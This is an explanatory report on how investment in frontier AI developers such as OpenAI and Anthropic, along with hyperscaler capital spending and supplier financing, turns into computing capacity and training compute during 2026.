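# Investment in Frontier AI: Its Effect on Compute Demand and the Pace of Development

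## Who is investing in frontier AI, and how much?

Investment in frontier AI is the money that investors, lenders and technology companies put into frontier developers, and into the chips and data centres their models need. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two largest that began as start-ups. Google and Meta, whose businesses were built on advertising, also train such models.

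Much of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic raise now comes from chip makers, cloud companies, state-backed funds, banks and the stock market, and the two developers spend a large part of it on computing power. The trade press still classes their fundraising as venture capital, the usual source of money for young technology companies. Venture capital funds buy shares in private companies in the hope of selling them later at a higher price.

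That computing power is usually called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the basic calculations a chip performs, in numbers of chips, or in gigawatts of electrical capacity at the data centres that house the chips. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, released in 2022.

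How a developer uses its compute matters as much as how much it has. Training compute is used to produce one finished model. Experimental compute is used for research runs that test ideas and never become a released model. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, mainly to serve customers. Spending on inference may bring in revenue, but it does not train a model.

Price-performance is the computing power that one dollar of chips buys. Lead time is the time between the decision to fund a computing project and its first use. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a developer trains its next model with ten times the compute of the last one, using methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Capability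 is harder to measure. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

### From the investor to the chip maker

When an investor buys new shares in OpenAI, the company spends some of the money on salaries and much of it on compute. It rents most of that compute from cloud providers, which run data centres and sell the use of them. The largest owners of clouds and data centres are called hyperscalers. They are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, though Meta builds mainly for itself. Cloud providers pay chip makers for processors, builders for data centres and power companies for electricity.

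OpenAI (2026) listed its suppliers at each of these links when it announced its spring funding round. It rents cloud capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google. Its chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and it is designing one of its own with Broadcom.

A cloud provider's spending on chips, servers and buildings is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets. Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that about 65% of its quarterly spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the other 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. A building can therefore outlast several generations of the chips inside it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reproduces Alphabet's statement in a quarterly tally of the four hyperscalers' spending.

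Companies in this chain commit money well before they pay it. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed nearly $900 billion in purchase commitments, which are contracts that oblige a company to pay for future computing capacity, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its computing providers depend on outside financing and credit support to buy chips, and that without this support capacity might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. Sellers of chips and cloud services also give their own customers investment, credit or guarantees, which is called supplier financing. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, are both suppliers to OpenAI and shareholders in it.

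### Rounds, valuations and cash

A funding round is a sale of shares by a private company to a group of investors on agreed terms. The price of one share, multiplied by the number of shares, gives the company's valuation. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) explains the pre-money valuation as what a company is worth before the new cash arrives. The post-money valuation adds the new cash:

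post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + money raised

new investors' stake = money raised ÷ post-money valuation

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, or $730 billion before the new money. Investors bought about 14% of the company, and the valuation applies the share price they agreed on to all of its shares.

News reports often don't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) does, reporting that OpenAI set out in September to raise at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, "not including the money raised". The post-money valuation would therefore be about $1.43 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Confusing the two measures would misstate the September valuation by only about 2%, or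 $30 billion, but would misstate the March valuation by $122 billion.

A more important distinction for compute is who sells the shares. In a primary investment, the investor buys new shares from the company, which receives the cash. In a secondary investment, the investor buys existing shares from another holder, such as an employee or an early backer, who receives the cash instead. A secondary sale can set a new valuation, make staff rich and persuade them to stay, but it gives the company no money to spend on chips.

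Even in a primary round, a company may not receive all the money at once. OpenAI called the $122 billion "committed capital". Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion of it, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the round would still total $87 billion, far more than any start-up had raised before.

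### From one billion dollars to 122 billion

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion when the developer had no product on sale. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, announced another $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025, and closed a $122 billion round at $852 billion in March 2026. The 2026 round was about eighteen times the size of the October 2024 round, and the valuation was a little more than five times as high.

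OpenAI's investors changed as its funding rounds grew. In the March 2026 round, Amazon invested $50 billion, while Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, invested $30 billion each. Together they provided $110 billion, or 90% of the total. The remaining $12 billion came from venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, asset managers, state-backed funds such as Temasek, and individuals, who invested over $3 billion through their banks. The term "venture capital" fits the round poorly, because about two-thirds of the money came from Amazon and Nvidia, which sell OpenAI cloud services and chips.

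OpenAI's valuation has changed little as a multiple of the revenue it forecasts for the following year. In October 2024, investors valued the company at about 13 times the $11.6 billion it reportedly projected for the next year, according to Fortune (2024). In late 2026, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 12 times the $105 billion it projected for 2027. Nearly all of the rise in valuation therefore rests on the rise in forecast revenue. It is uncertain whether OpenAI will meet the 2027 forecast, which has revenue tripling in a single year.

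Anthropic started later but caught up within a few months. It raised about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $65 billion in May. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports that the May round was nearly a third of global venture funding that quarter, and that Anthropic passed OpenAI as the most valuable private company on a list kept by Crunchbase, a market-data company.

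Other companies have raised much less than these two. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in the first quarter, around the time that his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it. Moonshot AI of China and Mistral AI of France each raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter. Those rounds were among the largest in the world that quarter, but each was about 3% of what OpenAI raised in March.

### What the venture totals measure

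Several companies that track venture capital worldwide reported exceptionally high investment in 2026. Investors put about $300 billion into start-ups in the first quarter, according to Crunchbase. AI companies received roughly $242 billion, or 80%, up from $59.6 billion, or 53%, a year earlier, according to *AI Captured 80% of Global Venture Funding* by insights4vc. Investment in the first half reached $510 billion, more than the $440 billion invested in all of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for $217 billion of the first-half total. The remaining $293 billion was still more than half the 2025 total, so the boom extended well beyond those two companies.

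Crunchbase's figure for global venture investment in the first quarter of 2026 rose from $297 billion in its first count (Teare, *Global VC investment hit a record $297B in Q1 2026*) to $305 billion by July. Trackers learn of some deals late and add them to the quarter in which they happened, a practice known as backfilling. It can affect comparisons, as can changes in what counts as an AI company, and insights4vc warns of both. The additions seem to have continued after July. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* gives Crunchbase's totals as $159 billion for the third quarter and $679 billion for the first nine months, which leaves $520 billion for the first half, compared with the $510 billion counted by July.

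KPMG, the accounting and consulting network, reports higher figures. The April edition of its *Venture Pulse* (KPMG, 2026) put the first quarter of 2026 at $330.9 billion. The July edition (KPMG, 2026) put the second quarter at $227.4 billion and the half-year at $560.4 billion. Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) gives KPMG's third-quarter figure, and newmoney's *KPMG* gives its total for the first nine months, $728.3 billion. That total is within $23 billion of KPMG's annual record, $750.9 billion in 2021.

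A third tracker, CB Insights, counted $698.3 billion for the nine months and $187.2 billion for the third quarter, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ. The article also reports that the third quarter was 14.8% below the second, which implies a first quarter of about $291 billion. CB Insights therefore has the lowest first-quarter figure of the three trackers and the highest third-quarter figure, so no fixed correction will convert one series into another.

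Figures from different trackers should not be combined to measure a change in funding. Crunchbase and KPMG each show funding falling by 48% between the first quarter and the third. Combining KPMG's first quarter with Crunchbase's third would give a fall of 52%, and combining Crunchbase's first quarter with CB Insights' third would give 39%, though no tracker's own data shows either fall.

The scope of a count can affect the total even more than its method. DataTribe, an investment firm, used data from PitchBook, another tracker, to count American rounds from the seed stage (a start-up's first outside money) to Series E (roughly its sixth). Help Net Security reports that the total was $187.25 billion over nine months. KPMG counted $267.2 billion raised by American companies in the first quarter alone. Both figures are for US venture capital in 2026, but DataTribe's excludes rounds after Series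 E, in which the very largest private companies raise their money.

All the series show that investment is concentrated in a small number of large deals. CB Insights found that the number of deals fell by 18% in the first nine months of 2026, to about 23,500, while the total invested doubled. The average deal grew from $23 million in 2025 to $49.8 million, but the median grew only from $3 million to $3.4 million. Quarterly venture totals, and AI's share of them, now depend largely on when two companies close their giant rounds. Calculated from CB Insights' figures, AI's share was about 77% in the first half of 2026 and 55% in the third quarter, when OpenAI's largest entry was $10 billion.

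### The stock market takes over

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic became the first major frontier developer to sell shares to the public. It sold 980 million shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion. This was the largest stock-market debut on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June. Anthropic raised another $26 billion at the same price through a private placement, a sale directly to chosen investors. The total of $107.3 billion was more than its two funding rounds in the first half of the year combined. The shares were new, so the money went to Anthropic rather than to existing shareholders.

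Two valuations of Anthropic were widely reported that day, and both are correct. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares. It was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which also counts shares it may have to issue under stock options, restricted stock and similar commitments, many of them to staff. These valuations imply about 13 billion and 18 billion shares, respectively. Private rounds usually quote diluted figures, so $1.5 trillion is the figure to compare with OpenAI's valuations. The new shareholders bought just under 10% of the company undiluted, or about 7% diluted.

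None of the $81.3 billion should appear in fourth-quarter venture totals. Trackers class a listing as an exit, the point at which venture investors can sell, and KPMG reports such sales separately. If Anthropic now raises its money on the stock market, venture funding may appear to shrink while investment in frontier AI grows.

OpenAI also planned to list in 2026 and filed in June, but it postponed the listing and turned to private investors. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered both figures. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the first part of the funding on 6 November. By 1 December the company was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had given investors more time to join, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the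 *Financial Times*. The expected investors included SoftBank, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The round was still open on 4 December, according to onvista's *OpenAI* (2026), and the listing had moved to the first half of 2027.

Reports on the round do not mention that a later listing may also delay $35 billion from Amazon, if that money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching its milestone. OpenAI does not urgently need the money from Amazon or from the round. It held more than $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, according to a report in The Information cited in finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026). The slow round reflects the price investors will pay in an uneasy market more than OpenAI's ability to pay its near-term bills.

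### What the hyperscalers spend

The four hyperscalers together spend an amount of the same order as all the world's venture capital, and they spend it directly on chips and buildings. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* compilation that Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their guidance for 2026, as of the end of October, added up to $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter alone they spent $210 billion, which Fitzgerald calculates is 84% of their spending in all of 2024. That implies they spent about $250 billion in 2024, roughly a third of the 2026 guidance.

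Only part of this capital expenditure (capex) goes to AI, and only part of that goes to frontier developers. Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter included spending on warehouses and vans, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion. The four companies' capex is an upper bound on what they built for AI in the period, but it excludes other builders such as Oracle and CoreWeave.

For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and retail, but that is becoming hard. The four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations less capex) fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet (minus $9.1 billion) and Meta, but not at Microsoft. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's twelve-month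 free cash flow went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings, sell bonds or sell new shares. According to Khaleej Times, chip makers and cloud companies have already raised hundreds of billions of dollars for their spending plans. Some of the borrowing is indirect. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and it will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Others must finance the remaining $33 billion or so, which is not part of Meta's capex even though Meta's rent will pay for it. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Its capex guidance for 2026 is less than a fifth of the combined total.

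The table shows the streams side by side. All the venture figures come from CB Insights, so that the first three rows belong to one series.

| Money | Amount | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital worldwide, all sectors | $698 billion | January–September 2026 | Коммерсантъ |
| Part of it that went to AI companies | $496 billion | January–September 2026 | Коммерсантъ |
| Part of it that went to OpenAI and Anthropic | $227 billion | January–September 2026 | Коммерсантъ |
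| Anthropic's share sale and private placement | $107 billion | November 2026 | Khaleej Times |
| OpenAI's credit line from banks, unused | $4.7 billion | March 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's revenue | $17 billion | July–September 2026 | Khaleej Times |
| OpenAI's expected revenue | $35 billion | All of 2026 | Exame |
| Capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $515 billion | January–September 2026 | Fitzgerald |
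| Free cash flow of the same four, after capex | $62 billion | Twelve months to September 2026 | Fitzgerald |

Over the first nine months of 2026, venture investment in AI companies almost equalled the capex of the four hyperscalers. The two totals overlap, so their sum of about a trillion dollars counts some money twice. If a pension fund buys a dollar of new OpenAI shares, OpenAI pays that dollar to Amazon for computing time, and Amazon pays it to Nvidia for a chip, the same dollar is counted in the venture total, Amazon's revenue, Amazon's capex and Nvidia's revenue, but it buys only one dollar's worth of new chips.

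Borrowing overlaps with capex in the same way, because the money raised from a bond is spent on data centres. Amazon's investment in OpenAI can also be counted more than once. The cash enters the venture figures as an investment and can return to Amazon as payment for cloud services, after which Amazon may spend it on capex. Convertible bonds, which Anthropic has also used, are a smaller problem. They begin as loans and can become shares, so a careless count will include them as both debt and equity.

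Capex is a better guide than funding rounds to how much hardware a company has bought, because it measures money spent on equipment. Funding rounds show how much a developer will be able to buy. The two amounts can differ widely. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic announced about $95 billion of new investment in the company and spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure.

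## How does investment become computing power?

Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Unspent money can still lead to new computing capacity, because suppliers are more willing to build, and lenders to finance, data centers for a customer that can clearly pay its bills for the next few years.

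### From the funding round to working chips

Usually, a funding round closes, the developer signs a contract for several years of capacity, a provider borrows against that contract, chips and power are ordered, and the capacity comes online. In practice, these steps overlap. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, traces them in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) through a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then less than $9 billion, so it could not have paid for the programme out of sales.

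Anthropic began by agreeing to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for five years. It leases the data-centre space for them from Fluidstack.

A new company, AI XPV Platform, then borrowed against the chip lease. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion. AI XPV buys and owns the racks of chips. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt, and the lenders have a claim on the racks if the rent stops. AI XPV is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists for one transaction, so its lenders know which payments and equipment back their loans.

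Most lenders wanted more than Anthropic's promise to repay, so Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, agreed to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt, a form of supplier financing. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference in rates.

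Separate loans pay for the buildings. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Each company owns one site and rents it to Fluidstack. The developers behind these companies already had land, permits and grid connections, so work could proceed on several sites at once.

AI XPV draws its loan in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expected lenders to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. The building loans had to come earlier, because a construction company needs money before there is anything to rent. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when the developer, TeraWulf, delivers it.

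These loans also give a rough breakdown of the cost, most of which goes to chips. The chip debt is about $34 billion for a little over one gigawatt, while the building debt is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Neither figure is the full cost.

Anthropic records the cost of compute only when the capacity becomes available, and it links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The $9 billion it spent in the first half of 2026 therefore reflects decisions from late 2024 and 2025, when it was a much smaller company. Most of what it raised in 2026 will become compute in 2027 or later.

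Google and Meta don't depend on funding rounds, and they own most of their AI chips, though both also rent capacity from other companies. Their frontier laboratories typically receive a share of the parent company's chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Executives who allocate chips between advertising systems and a new model affect the laboratory's compute in much the same way that investors affect Anthropic's.

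### Why modest equity supports larger commitments

Renting lets a developer use equipment that costs far more than the equity it has raised. Suppose Anthropic's rent repays the full $34.5 billion of chip debt in five equal yearly payments, at an average interest rate of 6%:

yearly payment = $34.5 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion

With $8.2 billion of equity, Anthropic could then use $34.5 billion of chips for a year. If the chips bring in enough revenue, it will cover the second year's rent, and the next round of equity can support another contract. The actual rent will differ somewhat because the interest rate on some of the debt is tied to US Treasury yields and the chips may still be worth something after five years. Space and electricity cost extra.

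Companies use equity to pay the early bills, before the computing capacity earns anything, and equity investors absorb losses if revenue falls short of expectations. Lenders supply most of the purchase price. Anthropic raised or announced about $202 billion from investors between January and November 2026, including its stock-market listing. By November it had signed commitments worth about four and a half times that amount.

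The arrangement depends on growth, because the rent is due even if customers leave. Anthropic wrote of its contract with Google that "if our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference". CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes this from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public.

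The cash that Anthropic is building up has so far come mainly from investors. *Anthropic IPO* (Waters, 2026), a commentary hostile to the company, gives $6.57 billion from operations and $110.74 billion from financing in the first nine months of 2026. Cash from operations is what remains after running costs, including most compute, so customers paid more than that figure. Even so, Anthropic could not have built up its reserves from sales alone.

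### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, in the version of its prospectus dated 10 November 2026. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of this, or about 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

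Anthropic could pay the whole first-year bill out of the cash it held before its listing. But from October 2027 to December 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, which is 45% more than Anthropic's revenue run rate of $81 billion in October 2026. Revenue also has to cover salaries, sales partners and other expenses. Anthropic will need much higher sales, more outside funding or smaller contracts.

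Earlier reports gave much lower totals, in large part because they counted different things. The draft CNA described in September listed $518 billion with six partners. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used the first public version, from 26 October, and counted $417 billion plus $125–150 billion of capacity due to start between 2028 and 2031. Tom's Hardware added up every deal named in that version, including equipment leases, and reached $782–807 billion. The next version, from 2 November, gave a total of $895.4 billion, which still excluded the $125–150 billion.

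Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, a narrower measure that excludes equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026.

The contract terms vary widely. The table combines amounts and conditions that Tom's Hardware and Infobae took from successive versions of the prospectus. Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that provide AI computing capacity.

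| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $121 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
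| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | 2033 | Only for late or poor delivery, or a serious breach |
| Lambda | About $41 billion | 2034 | Either side can end $35 billion of it if Lambda fails to secure a building |

About $214 billion (24%) of the $895.4 billion reported on 2 November was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities and regulatory approval. The share was similar in the September draft, where about 80% of the spending could not be cancelled or was payable regardless of use. The total therefore overstates what Anthropic must pay. It also overstates the capacity Anthropic can count on, because some of the conditions depend on its suppliers.

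Anthropic has warned that its providers could lose their financing and deliver less capacity, or deliver it late. The risk is probably smallest for equipment whose lenders have already committed their money, such as AI XPV's, and greater for contracts whose providers have yet to borrow. Large loans were still available in late October, when four financial firms agreed to fund a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment for lease to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

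Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its evidence is good for the near term, since lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to a programme that Anthropic announced when it was much smaller. But the evidence comes from a single developer's programme, and Broadcom backed 87% of the chip debt. Anthropic's warning is consistent with Epoch's conclusion because it covers contracts that run to 2045, and companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus.

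Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. If Anthropic buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak.

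In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded Anthropic's contracted computing capacity, and the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, Infobae reports. Its spending on compute and infrastructure fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58% in the third.

### What $16 billion bought OpenAI

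OpenAI's figures for 2025 allow a rough estimate of what a dollar of cloud spending buys. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. News reports put its cloud spending in 2025 at about $16 billion. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

price per H100e-hour = spending ÷ (average H100e over the year × 8,760)

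The average depends on how capacity grew during the year. If OpenAI added the same number of chips each month, the average is 1.05 million H100e and the price is $1.74 an hour. If capacity instead grew by the same percentage each month, more of it arrived late in the year, so the average is lower, at (1.7 − 0.4) ÷ ln(1.7 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.90 million, and the price is $2.03.

This calculation assumes that the whole cloud bill went on AI chips and the services needed to run them, and that OpenAI paid for every hour, whether or not the chips were busy. The H100e figures compare chips by their listed peak rate of 8-bit operations, which real workloads don't reach. The capacity figure probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Including them could add about 25%.

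The capacity estimate is a bigger source of error than the choice of average. Epoch AI's 90% range for the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. If capacity is added steadily each month, the low end gives a price of about $2.2 an hour and the high end about $1.4.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity at 1.74 million H100e, based mainly on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025) and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. That estimate didn't rely on the cloud bill, so the bill can be used to check it. Epoch AI's less precise estimate, based on spending and rental prices, was close to the first at 1.64 million H100e.

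The match is worse for 2024. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion that year while its capacity grew from about 100,000 to 400,000 H100e, which implies a price of $3.1 to $3.6 an hour per H100e. One-year H100 rentals had already fallen to a little over $2 an hour. OpenAI may have been paying for older, more expensive contracts or for other services, or its 2024 capacity may have been higher. The estimate based on spending is 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, compared with 384,000 for the estimate based on power.

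Anthropic seems to have paid less per unit of computing power. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its capacity grew from about 209,000 H100e to roughly 1.2 million that year. The same calculation gives $1.1 to $1.4 per H100e-hour. Amazon's and Google's own chips, which make up much of Anthropic's capacity, are cheaper than Nvidia's. But the year-end capacity estimate is based largely on an OpenAI memo about its rival, and Epoch AI warns that it could be biased. Anthropic may also have added most of its capacity late in the year, which would make the true price higher.

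At OpenAI's 2025 prices, an extra $1 billion would rent roughly 56,000 to 66,000 H100e for a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At those prices, that would rent an average of about 2.8 to 3.3 million H100e, roughly three times the 2025 average. But AI chip rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026 as supply tightened. If OpenAI had to pay that increase on all its compute, $50 billion would rent only 2.2 to 2.5 million H100e.

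### Spending and hardware in the growth of training compute

These totals cover everything a developer does with its chips. The compute used for single training runs has its own trend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and the price-performance of AI chips has improved by 1.49 times a year since 2023. The relation between them is:

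training compute = spending on the run × peak computing power per dollar × share of peak power used

Dividing the total growth factor of 5 a year by the 1.49 from better hardware leaves about 3.4, which must come from spending and better use of the chips. Because these factors multiply, logarithms are the best way to compare their contributions. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware explains about a quarter of the growth, and spending and better use together explain the rest.

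Longer runs also raise training compute, but they do not always count as extra spending. A developer that rents chips by the hour pays twice as much for a run that lasts twice as long. A developer that has bought its chips, or leased them for five years, pays nothing extra for the chips, but it cannot use them for anything else during the added time.

Epoch AI separately estimates that the cost of training is growing by 3.5 times a year. Multiplying that by 1.49, the annual growth in price-performance, gives 5.2, slightly more than the growth in training compute. On these figures, higher spending accounts for essentially all of the 3.4, leaving none to be explained by better use of the chips. But the figures are too rough to rule out better use, because the training trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023.

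Price-performance has also improved unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Developers who wanted more compute during the flat period had to spend more. Epoch AI has used a longer-run rate of about 30% a year for chip cost-effectiveness, which would leave a factor of 3.8 rather than 3.4 for everything else.

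The cost of a training run has been growing by 3.5 times a year, faster than the budgets that pay for it. OpenAI's cloud spending rose 2.4 times in 2025, and it plans to spend about three times as much in 2026 as it did in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose 2.7 times in 2025. If the cost of a training run keeps growing at the same rate, each run will take up a larger share of the developer's compute, until the developer has to slow the growth or take chips away from experiments and customers.

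### How developers divide their compute

At the end of 2025, the frontier laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and those at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Compute outside these laboratories serves cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI.

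Frontier developers use a large share of their compute for research and development (R&D). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its R&D compute in 2024 on research and experiments rather than on the final training runs of released models. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that final runs were a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies it examined, including MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers.

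A company that can copy methods from the leaders might need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's figures fit that idea, but Z.ai's do not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Anthropic divides its compute spending between R&D and serving customers. Epoch AI, working from projections reported in the press, estimates that in 2025 the company spent about $4.1 billion (60%) on training and $2.7 billion (40%) on inference. The training figure appears to include experiments as well as final runs.

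Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate the division for the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

| Use of Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
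| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Customers' share of the compute fell over the same period, even though revenue grew fourteenfold. Serving them cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 88 cents a year earlier. A shortage of chips may also have held down the serving figure, since Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had.

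The R&D figure is imprecise because Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides their cost. R&D also includes its own staff's use of Claude. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, R&D accounted for 66% to 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, depending on how much was spent on free access. If final training runs are a minority of R&D compute, as at the three companies Epoch AI compared, they accounted for less than about 37% of total compute spending.

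## What happens when suppliers fund their own customers?

Some of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on compute comes from the companies that sell them the compute. A chip maker or cloud company buys shares in the developer, the developer spends the cash on chips or cloud services, and the supplier books the spending as revenue. Critics call this circular. Suppliers have often financed their customers, as makers of telephone equipment did in the 1990s. The practice does little harm if the customer would have bought anyway and can pay, but it is more worrying if the supplier is in effect paying for its own sales.

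### One deal from the first payment to the last

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

If both suppliers pay the maximum, Anthropic receives $15 billion in cash and the suppliers receive shares. Neither supplier records an expense, because each has swapped cash for another asset.

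Microsoft then has to provide the capacity, and it buys many of its AI chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's customers generally pay shortly after delivery, while Microsoft bills Anthropic over several years, so Nvidia gets its revenue before Anthropic has paid for most of the computing. Anthropic's commitments to Microsoft have since grown.

Once Anthropic has paid the last bill, it has used the computing power, and both suppliers have booked their sales and may still own their shares. The suppliers' $15 billion covers only half of the original $30 billion, so Anthropic has to get the rest from customers or other investors.

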